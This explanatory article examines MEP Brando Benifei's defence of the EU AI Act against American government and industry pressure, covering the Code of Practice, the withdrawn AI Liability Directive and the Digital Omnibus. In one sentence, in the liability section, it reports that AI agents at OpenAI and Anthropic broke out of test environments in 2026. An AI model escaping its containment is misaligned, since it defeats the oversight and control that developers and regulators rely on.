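# Brando Benifei on US pressure against EU AI regulation

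## The AI Act, Benifei's role and the American case against the rules

Brando Benifei is an Italian member of the European Parliament who co-led the Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The law came into force on 1 August 2024. Donald Trump returned to the White House less than six months later, and during 2025 his administration and several large American technology companies pressed the EU to loosen its digital rules, including those on AI. Benifei publicly argued that Europe should not give way. The two sides disagreed about whether the rules were good and who should set them, and the American side in particular switched between these questions.

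Benifei is in his third term and sits with the Socialists and Democrats, the Parliament's main centre-left group. According to the International Institute of Communications' *Brando Benifei MEP*, in the previous term he was one of the two co-rapporteurs who led the Parliament's work on the draft AI Act, and he now coordinates his group's work in the international trade committee. Eunews reported in *EU Parliament, three Italian delegation presidents and five vice presidents* (2024) that he also became chair of the Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States in October 2024. He still held that post in November 2026.

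Because Benifei negotiated the law, he knows its text and history better than almost anyone, but he is also defending his own work. He was the Parliament's regular contact for the politicians who wanted the law changed. In April 2025 he led the delegation to Washington for three days of talks, mainly with members of Congress, shortly after Trump had announced tariffs on much of the world, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs travel to Washington DC to discuss transatlantic relations with US counterparts*. His trade role gave him a say in how his group responded to those tariffs. None of these offices lets him negotiate for the EU, which is the job of its executive, the European Commission.

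### What the AI Act requires

Under Article 2, the Act covers any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Osborne Clarke reproduces the article in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law would matter much less in Washington if it covered only companies based in the EU.

High-risk AI systems are those used where errors can do serious harm, such as in hiring, policing, border control or medical devices. Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the provider of such a system must manage its risks throughout its life, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and reach a suitable level of accuracy and cybersecurity. These requirements apply regardless of the size of the underlying model, and a ten-person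 company selling software that ranks job applicants must meet them too.

Haeck (2025) reports in POLITICO's *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition* that the Commission proposed the Act in 2021 and that legislators added obligations for general-purpose models after ChatGPT took off. These models can do many different tasks and sit inside many products. Every provider of such a model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

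Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. The legal definition is long, but it comes down to large-scale harm (to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole) that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the products that rely on them. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, that is, basic calculations such as additions and multiplications. The number is a stand-in. A company can count operations before release, while nobody can measure systemic risk directly, and a provider may try to rebut the presumption. Under *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024), the provider of such a model must:

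- evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
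- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The Act took effect in stages. The original dates, from *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024), were these:

| Date as first enacted | What began to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
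| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest, including duties on most high-risk systems and the Commission's power to fine model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on high-risk systems under Article 6(1), chiefly AI in products that already fall under EU safety law |

A July 2026 amendment delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for those used in hiring and policing, as Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

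The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for a model provider at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher amount once turnover passes €500 million, so it sets the maximum for the companies in this dispute. A firm with €100 billion in sales could be fined up to €3 billion. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take account of any commitments the provider has made in a code of practice. This gives some legal weight to the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which tells providers how they can comply with the Act. The Code was the document that American officials and companies attacked most directly in 2025.

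### Vance in Paris

JD Vance, the American vice president, made the best-known statement of the administration's position at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, with the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, in the audience. His complaints had different targets, though press reports tended to combine them.

Vance spoke forcefully about AI regulation in general but was not very specific. *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris* (CBS News) quotes him as saying that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He hoped for a "deregulatory flavor" in the summit's conversations and wanted Europeans to approach AI with more optimism. He never names the AI Act in lmmx (2025), *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, which a GitHub user posted after a chatbot had corrected its grammar. The transcript is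 good enough to show what Vance talked about, but less reliable for his exact words.

He did name the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how online platforms handle content, and criticized it on free speech grounds. He accepted that governments should stop predators from reaching children online, but objected to "massive regulations" on taking down content and to governments keeping adults from opinions that officials regard as misinformation. He also said the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, burdened smaller firms with endless compliance costs and led some of them to block European users.

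Two press reports misplaced some of Vance's remarks. VOA's *Vance tells Europeans that heavy regulation could kill AI* (2025), a Reuters report, says he called Europe's AI regulations "massive", but in the transcript he used that word for the Digital Services Act. Bloomberg's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (2025) puts his remark about blocking European users directly after the Digital Services Act, though he made it about the GDPR. These are small slips, but the first makes the speech look more like an attack on the AI Act than it was.

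He had invited other countries to follow the American model of AI policy if it made sense for them, but he was firmer about the treatment of American firms. He said the administration was troubled by reports of foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies with international business, and that "America cannot and will not accept that". He did not distinguish there between AI law, content law and competition law, so both the invitation and the warning arguably apply to the AI Act.

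The United States also declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and trustworthy AI, which more than 60 countries signed, including China, according to the Los Angeles Times article *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*.

### The case against the rules

The simplest American argument is that it is too early to regulate AI, because the industry is young, nobody knows which uses will matter, and a law written now would turn today's guesses into obligations. Vance said that restricting development at this stage would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, added in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* that if layers of precautionary rules weaken Western technology companies, authoritarian governments will fill the gap.

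The Act's history lends this some support. Haeck reports that Audrey Herblin-Stoop, a lobbyist for the French AI company Mistral, recalled at a 2025 panel that people had wanted to "force generative AI into this Act" rather than wait five more years for another law. Her remark also shows that concern about the rules was not only American.

There was little evidence, though, that the AI Act was stifling anything when Vance spoke in February 2025, because only its general provisions and bans had begun to apply, nine days earlier. His examples came from older laws. He also pointed out that more than half of an estimated $700 billion of AI spending in 2028 would probably go to the United States, and credited the country's open regulatory environment. That figure reflects where investors expect to spend, but it doesn't measure how much of the difference is due to regulation rather than, say, deeper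 capital markets or the largest AI companies already being there.

Another argument is that rules aimed at powerful firms may end up protecting them, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company needs lawyers, documentation and tests however many customers it has, and small companies often can't absorb that cost the way big ones can. Vance went further and told his audience to be suspicious when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, since the incumbent may be the one that gains.

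This fits the high-risk duties fairly well, because they reach small software companies, but it fits Article 55 badly, because only well-funded developers can train models above 10^25 operations. Some of the loudest objections to the rules for those models came from incumbents. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, did not share Vance's view on this point. Writing for the Chamber in December 2024, Heiber and Torres (2024) complained that a draft of the Code set *lighter* requirements for smaller firms. They argued that duties should follow the risk of the application and not just the size of the company. That position is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaint that Europe's rules crush start-ups.

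The companies themselves mainly objected that the draft Code demanded things the Act did not, which was a narrower argument and probably the strongest legally. Heiber and Torres had already objected to testing by unspecified third parties and to disclosures that might expose trade secrets. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" and said Meta would not sign it as it stood. Google's parent, Alphabet, thought the provisions on copyright and third-party testing went too far, according to Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*. Boniface de Champris of CCIA, a trade body for large technology companies, told POLITICO that drafters had lost months on matters outside the Act's agreed scope, including a proposal that EU legislators had explicitly rejected. *How to Finalise the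 GPAI Code*, on CCIA's policy site, argued that if a voluntary code asks for more than the law does, the companies that sign it put themselves at a disadvantage. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was milder, saying the Code could be helpful provided it didn't try to do too many competing things at once.

In April the American government made the same complaint. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) reported in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments to say that the Code should not be adopted in its current form. Haeck quotes the Mission's objection from POLITICO's copy of the letter: "Several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act." The Mission asked for changes "to better enable AI innovation", borrowing a theme from the Commission's recent speeches. One of the people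 who described the letter to Volpicelli and colleagues said the Mission had also raised concerns about the AI Act as a whole and offered the Commission its technical experts.

The Mission's sentence, taken literally, proves little. Legislators deliberately left the detail to codes of practice, so any useful code would contain elements that are missing from the Act. The question is whether each element spells out an existing duty or creates a new one, and that is sometimes hard to tell. Article 55, for instance, requires a provider to evaluate its model but does not say that outsiders must do it. Anyone who objected to compulsory outside testing therefore had a real legal argument, whatever the merits of the testing.

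Haeck found that the letter repeated many concerns that technology executives and lobbyists had already aired, so the government and the companies are not independent sources of criticism. Kaplan had said in February that the administration was ready to defend American technology companies, and that Meta would make sure officials understood what the company was experiencing in Europe.

The last part of the American case is that European rules fall mostly on American companies. Heiber and Torres warned that the Code could "disproportionately burden U.S. companies". At Davos in January 2025, Trump described EU fines on technology firms as "a form of taxation". When the Commission fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million that April, under competition rules and not the AI Act, a White House spokesman called it "economic extortion". The complaint predates Trump's presidency. Velliet (2026)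 notes in *Trump II vs. Digital Governance*, a study for the French institute Ifri, that Barack Obama said in 2015 that Europe's response to Google and Facebook was sometimes a mask for protectionism, and that the Biden administration tried to slow and dilute European digital laws while attempting to regulate the big platforms at home.

The complaint is largely right about which companies bear the burden. Velliet explains that the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act (the EU's law on the market power of the largest technology firms) and national digital taxes all use size thresholds. These apply mainly to American companies because those companies dominate the sector, not because of their nationality. The AI Act's threshold is based on training operations instead of users or revenue, but the result is similar. Of the five developers whose signatures the Code needed, according to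 Haeck, four are American (Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic) and one, Mistral, is European. Mistral's inclusion counts against the idea that the EU wrote these rules to protect its own leading companies.

Many American officials were less concerned with the distribution of costs than with censorship and sovereignty. Velliet finds that more than 60% of their posts on X criticising European digital rules, from January 2025 to early February 2026, were about censorship or free speech. Some called the rules an attack on American sovereignty, or "extraterritorial", even where they covered business that American companies do in Europe. Redrafting Article 55 or the Code could not satisfy that objection, because those officials dispute the EU's right to impose rules on American companies at all.

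## Benifei's argument that Europe should decide its own AI rules

In different places during 2025, Benifei answered officials who dispute the EU's right to regulate American companies. He argued that Europeans make their laws democratically, so nobody should be able to threaten them into changing those laws. He also argued that the AI Act only sets conditions for selling in Europe, and that they are the same for every developer. He suspects, too, that some of the American talk about free speech is really about money. These claims don't all depend on each other, and some are much stronger than others.

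### Laws made in Europe

On 6 May 2025 the European Parliament debated "a unified EU response to unjustified US trade measures" (*Verbatim report of proceedings*, 2025). Benifei told the chamber, "We decide our laws in Europe for Europeans." He spoke in Italian, and Partei des Fortschritts, a small German party, publishes this unofficial English translation.

He also said that the tariffs' only real aim was to overturn Europe's "democratic and social model" by breaking down its rules on food, the environment and people's rights against technology giants. But Trump announced tariffs on much of the world, including many countries with no comparable technology laws, so European rules can't have been the only reason. Benifei's argument doesn't need this claim, because the EU has the right to make its own laws whatever the tariffs were for.

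Others in the European Parliament shared Benifei's wish for a firm response. *EU Parliament urges firm response against Trump on tariffs* (Bonini, 2025) reported that the Socialists, Liberals, Greens and the Left all favoured a hard line, while the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) was more cautious.

Exporters always have to obey laws that voters in their own country had no say in. A European drug maker that sells in the United States follows American safety rules, and few people think this violates European sovereignty. American companies that must obey the EU's AI law are in the same position, so the fact that no American voted for the law is a weak objection to Benifei's appeal to democracy.

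The appeal to democracy is also a weaker defense of strict AI rules than Benifei wants. If elected Europeans may pass a strict AI law, they may also loosen it, and Europe would still be deciding its own rules. He thinks much of the loosening would be a mistake (in November 2025 he called delays and reduced transparency "not acceptable"), but to show this he needs an argument about what the rules are for.

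In *La costruzione dell'AI Act*, published in an Italian law journal, Benifei (2025) wrote that the aim was to reaffirm a European model of governance, built on fundamental rights, legal certainty and democratic transparency, as well as to regulate a new technology. He contrasted this model with technological laissez-faire and authoritarian state control, without naming the countries he had in mind. He recalled hearing from people wrongly flagged as fraudsters by opaque welfare algorithms and from workers screened out by automated hiring. These cases support the duties on high-risk systems quite well, but they have less to do with the rules for general-purpose models, for which he cited misleading content, bias and disinformation campaigns.

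The same article suggests that the European model is less settled than the phrase implies. Europeans also disagreed with each other about how much surveillance a democratic state should allow itself. Some national governments wanted broad exceptions to the ban on real-time facial recognition in public places. The Parliament resisted, and those exceptions were the hardest part of the negotiations. The final Act lets police use the technology in some cases.

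### What counts as blackmail

In a debate on 8 October 2025 about promoting EU digital rules and protecting European sovereignty, Benifei said, "We will not accept blackmail and pressure from Big Tech and foreign governments", and accused them of wanting to erase Europe's regulatory autonomy. Pressure to defend those rules had been rising since the EU and the United States reached a trade agreement that summer, according to *Promoting and protecting digital sovereignty in the EU*, a European Parliament briefing for the debate.

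This treats different kinds of behaviour as blackmail, which requires a threat to do harm unless the other side gives way. Meta's complaint that the Code of Practice was unworkable was not blackmail, and neither was the US Mission's letter in April, which asked for changes and offered technical experts. Governments routinely comment on each other's draft rules, and Benifei had spent three days making Europe's case in Washington. The word fits much better when a government threatens tariffs or sanctions because of a particular law. In September he had accused Trump of doing this, saying that the president was threatening Europe "because he does not like our laws". Vance's warning in Paris falls in between, since he said America would not accept the treatment of its companies but named no penalty.

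Benifei was also willing to use economic threats. In the May debate he said Europe should be ready to answer with "strong countermeasures" on American goods and services if negotiations failed. Those measures would be a response to tariffs, not an attempt to rewrite a domestic American law, which is a reasonable distinction. But his willingness to use them means that his objection can't be to economic pressure in general.

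Benifei judges the companies by whose interests they serve. *Don't let Big Tech rewrite EU law*, published by the EESC, the EU's advisory body for employers, unions and civil society, quotes him as saying at an EESC event that digital rules should keep "the interests and profits of a few from prevailing over the public interest". A company's interest in its own profits is a good reason for legislators to discount what it tells them, but it doesn't make lobbying blackmail, and small European firms lobby for their own profits too.

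The Commission agreed with Benifei in principle that Europe should decide its own rules. Von der Leyen had told the European Parliament in September, "We set our own standards. We set our own regulations," as quoted in a Parliament briefing. Benifei complained that she had passed over Trump's threats in the same speech.

### The AI Act as a condition of entry

Benifei made the best legal argument for his position in Washington in September 2025, at an event with the podcast RegulatingAI. He called the Act "a set of rules for products to enter our market", according to the podcast's press release (RegulatingAI, 2025). In an interview on the podcast, which Mukherjee wrote up for The American Bazaar, he also said the Act applies to all developers who want to put their products on the European market.

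Suppose a Californian developer with €40 billion in annual worldwide turnover wants to offer in the EU a model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. It must meet the basic duties on documentation, copyright and training content. It must also meet the heavier duties of Article 55 unless it rebuts the presumption of systemic risk.

If it breaks these rules, the maximum fine is 3% of its turnover:

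0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

The maximum fine is based on worldwide turnover, so it doesn't fall if the company sells little in Europe. If a tenth of its sales, or €4 billion, came from the EU, the largest possible fine would equal 30% of a year's European revenue. This is perhaps the best reason for an American company to feel that the law also reaches its business in the United States.

Suppose that the developer keeps its model and everything built on it out of the EU. However powerful the model is, the developer doesn't have to send the AI Office any documentation or incident reports, and it avoids the risk of a €1.2 billion fine. But it gives up the €4 billion in European sales. That may be a bad bargain, but large companies have made similar choices. Alfieri's *European rules an added value also for companies* describes complaints from large non-EU companies that unclear rules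 were keeping new technology out of Europe. Benifei replied that the products were blocked because of a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, which had nothing to do with the AI Act.

### Does the Act apply outside Europe?

In the same Washington remarks, Benifei also described the Act in a way that sounded much more like American officials' complaints. Because the Act sets conditions of entry, he said, "it regulates the developers everywhere in the world". But Anna Cavazzini, a German Green who had visited Washington with six other members of the Parliament that February, told Axios (2025) that neither the AI Act nor the EU's two platform laws had "exterritorial implications". She said companies did not have to follow the rules outside Europe.

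Benifei's and Cavazzini's statements are mostly compatible on who owes duties, and both are right about the €40 billion company. Benifei meant that a developer that sells in Europe must follow the EU's rules even if it is based in California. Cavazzini meant that the EU doesn't regulate what the same developer sells to Americans.

But Cavazzini's word "implications" is too broad, because the Act clearly affects what companies do abroad. The Californian developer would probably train one model for all its markets. Its staff would run the required tests in California, and the cybersecurity duty would cover servers in the United States. Under the Act's preamble, the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place. Making a separate European model would be expensive, so American customers may well end up with the model the company tested for Europe.

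Article 2 of the Act also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems that nobody sells in the EU, if the output is used there. For example, a firm in Texas might rank job applicants with its own software and send the list to an employer in Germany. The software never enters the European market, but the firm could still have duties under the Act. The firm does have a connection to Europe, but a looser one than Benifei's description suggests.

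Many European politicians want these effects abroad. In Washington, Benifei also expressed the hope that "together we set global standards", and in October the EPP's Andreas Schwab said much the same in the EPP Group's *European rules for Europe!* (2025). They can fairly say that the EU doesn't govern American sales, but they can't fairly deny that the Act has effects outside Europe while hoping it will set standards for the world. Still, those effects arise mostly because companies choose to sell in Europe, which makes the American charge of an attack on sovereignty hard to sustain.

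### Equal rules and unequal burdens

Benifei's claim of equal treatment is nearly true of the legal text. Article 54 makes one small distinction by requiring model providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, which would cost the Californian developer very little. The larger issue is the American complaint that identical duties apply mostly to American companies.

He told his Washington audience that the EU's approach was not about protectionism. His journal article contains better evidence than this assurance. During the negotiations, he writes, national governments feared that duties on general-purpose models would penalise *European* developers. They would hardly have worried about this if they had seen the rules as a way to hold back American rivals. (Benifei is an interested witness, but the story is not especially flattering to a law he helped write.)

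Burdens also differ by company size, and here he had more specific answers. Replying in English to a question in the October debate, he said he had successfully pushed to require every member state to set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies develop and test AI products under a regulator's supervision before launching them. He wanted to focus simplification on start-ups and smaller companies, but thought Europe would be on the wrong path "if we just deregulate". His article also mentions simpler obligations for small firms and guidance for start-ups, and Alfieri reports that Benifei wanted public funds to help companies comply.

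Sandboxes seem useful for a company that doesn't know what the law requires of its product. They do less to reduce the ongoing cost of compliance, and they only help companies that get a place. The Act originally gave governments until August 2026 to open them, so in October 2025 Benifei was largely describing a future benefit. Public funding would address costs more directly, but the Act itself creates no fund for this.

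Critics on the right saw a much more fundamental problem. In *Volker Schnurrbusch, October 8, 2025, EU Digital Rules*, a speech from the same debate translated on a blog of speeches by the far-right German party AfD, Schnurrbusch (2025) asked why risk capital flows to California and Texas and not to Germany and France. He blamed the Commission, which he called "hostile to business and growth". He named the Digital Services Act and Digital Markets Act but not the AI Act. His question is a good one, though regulation is only one possible answer. Benifei pointed to fragmented financial markets and wanted more support for young companies trying to grow.

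He was also unusually open about accepting some economic cost. "I'm happy as a European to be less competitive on something", he said in Washington, if this protected certain values. On the podcast he asked whether anyone really wanted doctors to diagnose patients with untested AI, and said that "not every innovation is good". These statements are more candid than his prediction, which Alfieri also reports, that companies would discover European rules to be "an added value". The rules might help some firms and hurt others, since tested medical software may be easier to sell, while a company that wants to sell manipulative software loses that business. The size of the overall cost matters a great deal, but neither Benifei nor Schnurrbusch offered a figure in the debate.

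### The free speech dispute

A second question in the October debate was about AI-generated disinformation. Benifei answered that he had often discussed free speech on his visits to the United States and thought it "has been used sometimes to cover economic interests". He added that Europe should not give up the AI Act's transparency rules for an absurd idea of "unregulated free speech".

Some circumstantial evidence supports his suspicion. In his Paris speech, Vance complained about censorship and also warned about the treatment of American technology firms. The White House also objected fiercely to the competition fines on Apple and Meta, which had nothing to do with free speech.

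However, many people who complain about censorship have no obvious financial stake in American technology companies. Brussels Signal's *MEPs and experts call for Commission to tackle DSA's free speech concerns* (2025) describes an event in May at which members of the Parliament from several parties asked the Commission to review the Digital Services Act. Lawyers from ADF International, a conservative Christian legal group, joined them. The October debate divided left and right over free expression and foreign interference, according to Agence Europe's *Between accusations of censorship and strategic autonomy, European Parliament is divided*. Schnurrbusch accused the EU of wanting to censor opinion so that only its own propaganda would spread. By saying "sometimes", Benifei allows that some critics are sincere, but he then has to answer them on the merits. Even an official who raises free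 speech purely to protect Meta's profits might be right that a particular rule suppresses lawful speech.

His stronger reply is that this dispute is mostly about another law. Laura Caroli of the Washington think tank CSIS was referring to laws on digital services when she introduced the American charge of "digital censorship" in CSIS's *EU’s Perspective on Digital Regulations with the Lead Negotiator* (2025). The AI Act has no comparable system for removing posts. It requires labels on deepfakes and some other AI-generated material, but a labelled video can stay online. Some Americans would object to compulsory labels too, but that is a milder complaint than censorship. Benifei blurred the distinction by saying that the AI Act also contained rules "to prevent disinformation", when the Act doesn't generally prohibit false statements.

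### Dependence on American technology

A legal right to make rules is less useful to a government that depends on the companies it regulates. Benifei had raised this problem on 13 February 2025, two days after Vance's speech, in a debate about communications infrastructure. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) introduced the subject with concerns about foreign influence, particularly from China and Russia, but Benifei talked mainly about an American company. Italy was considering Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite network, for government communications, and Benifei asked whether Europe could risk Washington interrupting the service, as he said had happened once in Ukraine. He didn't want to rule out any technology, but he said Europe had to keep "the necessary control and confidentiality" for security purposes. He had the same worry about submarine cables and mobile networks.

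Politicians well outside his group shared the concern. Henna Virkkunen, now the commissioner for technological sovereignty, said at her 2024 confirmation hearing that 80% of Europe's technology came from outside the EU, according to the European Parliament's record. Schwab argued that the EU "cannot be sovereign" while its core digital infrastructure depends on technology controlled elsewhere. The Parliament's *European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure* records that in January 2026 MEPs passed a resolution, by 471 votes to 68, that tied sovereignty to reducing such dependencies.

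For the AI Act, the difficulty is mainly enforcement. If European hospitals and ministries come to rely on the Californian developer's model, the Commission can still fine the company, but forcing the model off the market would hurt those users too. The company would know this when it negotiated. The developer also depends on its European revenue, but a regulator can threaten exclusion much more credibly when users have good alternatives.

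Benifei's proposals in October were partly about Europe deciding its own AI rules. He asked for a European digital authority to centralise more of the enforcement, money for digital infrastructure and "EuroStack", a plan for European-made technology from chips to cloud services. He also wanted EU institutions "without vetoes". The authority could come soonest, since it needs no new chips or data centres. It would also give the Parliament the strong European authority it sought in the AI Act negotiations, which instead produced an AI Office inside the Commission. Vetoes matter more for a united response to American pressure than for AI rules, since governments adopted the AI Act by qualified majority and no single country could have blocked it. His November 2025 report on EU institutions proposed extending majority voting, starting with foreign policy.

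European alternatives to American technology will take much longer. In his February speech, Benifei described IRIS², the EU's secure satellite project, as part of the answer to Starlink and complained that it was already late.

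## Whether American pressure changed European AI rules

In March 2025, Benifei told Fortune, "I think there is pressure coming from the United States". There plainly was, but it is harder to tell whether it changed anything, because many Europeans wanted the same changes as Washington and some had asked for them earlier. During 2025 the Commission gave up on an AI liability law, the experts writing the Code of Practice loosened one of their drafts, and the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties. The evidence of American influence is strongest for the Code, but even that evidence is mostly the timing of the changes.

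### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make it easier to claim damages for harm from AI. The AI Act does little to help with such claims, because its fines punish a company without compensating the person it harmed. To win damages, that person usually has to prove that the company was at fault, that they suffered a loss, and that the fault caused the loss. Proving the cause is very hard when it involves software that the claimant can't inspect.

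Under the proposal, national courts could order companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk system that may have caused damage, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. It also contained a "presumption of causality", which a company could rebut. For example, a well-qualified applicant rejected by a hiring system might suspect that the provider trained it on poor data, and could ask a court to order the provider to hand over its records. If the records showed that the provider had broken its duties, and that this had probably affected the system's output, the court would presume that the breach did affect it. The provider could rebut the presumption by showing that the bad data made no difference. The applicant would still have to prove that the rejection caused a loss.

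On 11 February 2025, the day of Vance's speech in Paris, the Commission published a work programme that listed the proposed AI liability directive for withdrawal. The Commission cited the lack of agreement on a final text and kept open the option of a new proposal, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Benifei, who was negotiating the file for the Socialists, expressed disappointment, as did Axel Voss, the German EPP member who led the Parliament's work on it and warned of a "Wild West". Supporters of the directive mainly blamed pressure from the technology industry.

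Benifei returned to the subject on 10 March, in a debate on cutting red tape. "Simplifying is necessary, deregulating is not", he said, in a translation published by Partei des Fortschritts. He called the withdrawal a wrong choice that left citizens with too little legal protection and confused smaller companies. In that speech, he did not mention the United States and treated the withdrawal as part of the Commission's own deregulation drive.

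The coincidence of dates is weak evidence of American influence. The Commission prepares its work programme well in advance, so a speech on the day of publication can't explain what was in it. The Commission might have wanted to please an administration whose views it already knew, but there is more evidence for the stated reason. Ioana Mazilescu, a Commission official, told a parliamentary committee a week later that the main problem was the difficulty of the file. In October 2026, Jozef Síkela, a commissioner, said the Commission had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance by the Council", where national governments sit (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Virkkunen denied that American pressure was the cause, but she would have been unlikely to admit it if it were.

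The proposal was more than two years old by then, and Voss had not yet published his draft report. Some of that delay came from legislators pausing the file until they finished the AI Act. Poland, which chaired the Council in early 2025, also wanted to continue. But the Parliament was divided too. In May 2025 its internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, and asked the committee in charge to propose rejecting it. That opinion came too late to cause the withdrawal, but it suggests that an agreement was unlikely even without American involvement.

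Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* mentions pressure from big technology companies after the American election, but finds that the directive was "always on shaky ground in Europe". That seems right. The EU had just adopted a revised Product Liability Directive, which makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, so opponents could say that Europe already had a liability law for software. American pressure may have made it easier to withdraw a proposal that was already failing.

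In April 2025 Benifei and Voss wrote to von der Leyen and two commissioners to ask for an updated AI Liability Directive in the digital simplification package due at the end of the year, Agence Europe reported. They warned that without common rules the law would fragment and people harmed by AI would have weaker protection, according to MLex's *AI Liability Directive withdrawal in EU triggers concern over legal gaps* (2025). Their request made some sense as simplification, since a company selling across Europe would otherwise face different liability rules in different countries. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal that October and did not revive it in the package.

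The argument started again in 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments. In an interview, according to Soares, Benifei argued that the AI Act's fines do not compensate victims, and that fault and causation are particularly hard to prove when a system makes autonomous decisions. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak urged the Commission in a debate on 22 October to "stop scrapping rules to please" Trump. Síkela gave his account of reluctant governments in the same debate. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member, said the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

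### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice mattered sooner, because it dealt with duties that were already law and would apply from August 2025. Fortune compared how its first three drafts treated discrimination and threats to democracy:

| Draft | Large-scale discrimination | Disinformation and risks to democracy |
|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | A systemic risk for providers to consider | Large-scale disinformation and misinformation are systemic risks |
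| Second, December 2024 | A systemic risk for providers to consider | No specific mention of disinformation, but large-scale manipulation that threatens democratic values is a systemic risk |
| Third, March 2025 | Optional | Risks to democratic processes are optional |

The official summary of the third draft described the optional items as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

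On 25 March, Benifei was the first to sign a letter to Virkkunen from current and former legislators who had helped negotiate the Act. They argued that risks to fundamental rights and democracy count as systemic, so providers must assess and reduce them. A code can explain how to meet that duty but can't remove part of it. The signatories called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow an agreed law in this way and said voluntary assessment "was never the intention" of the deal. They asked Virkkunen to reject the final code if necessary, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

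They were right that a code can't amend a law, but that also means a weak code would have left the legal duty in place. In practice, though, providers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission would have struggled to fine a company for ignoring a risk that an approved code treated as optional.

There was also a reasonable case for the third draft. Systemic risks have to come from the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas even a simple hiring tool can discriminate. The argument is weaker for disinformation, because a more capable model can plausibly write more persuasive propaganda and aim it at more people.

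American companies had complained that the drafts included requirements beyond those in the Act, while Benifei complained that the third draft omitted some of the Act's requirements. Both complaints could be correct, since they were mostly about different provisions.

A Commission spokesperson told Fortune that the Commission would answer the letter in due course and "reserves its position" until the final draft. Marietje Schaake, a former MEP and one of the independent experts writing the Code, was friendlier, praising what the letter said about the law's scope and noting its suggestions for better wording. Benifei met the AI Office's experts on the day he sent the letter and came away thinking they had considered the signatories' points.

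Benifei suspected that the political climate had helped weaken the draft, and the timing fits. The third draft appeared a month after Vance's speech and after Meta's announcement that it would not sign the Code as it stood. Fortune also reported that leading American AI companies had stepped up their lobbying. But the experts had already dropped the explicit reference to disinformation in December 2024, before Trump took office, and the US Mission's letter came in April, too late to have caused the changes in March. According to ANSA, almost a thousand stakeholders took part in the drafting, including representatives of European governments. Company lobbying probably had some effect, but it is much harder to say that the Trump administration did.

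The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, gave the letter's signatories part of what they wanted. A company that signs the Code must now consider risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole when identifying its model's systemic risks, which was previously optional. But the Code names only four risks that every company that signs must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination isn't on that list, so a provider can consider it and conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

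The final text also kept testing by outside evaluators, with exceptions, although American companies had fought it since the early drafts. Between March and July, the Code became somewhat stronger on fundamental rights, which suggests that American pressure was not decisive. The letter may have helped strengthen it, though other people involved in the drafting had also objected.

### The Digital Omnibus

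On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act. Duties for high-risk AI systems would start only after the Commission had confirmed that technical standards or similar tools were available (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Stand-alone systems, such as software for ranking job applicants, would then have six months to comply, with a final deadline of 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products would have twelve months, with a final deadline of 2 August 2028.

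The proposal would also make some permanent changes. Companies would no longer have to ensure that their staff understood AI, and providers would no longer have to register certain systems that they themselves had judged not to be high-risk. But the AI Office would gain power over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company.

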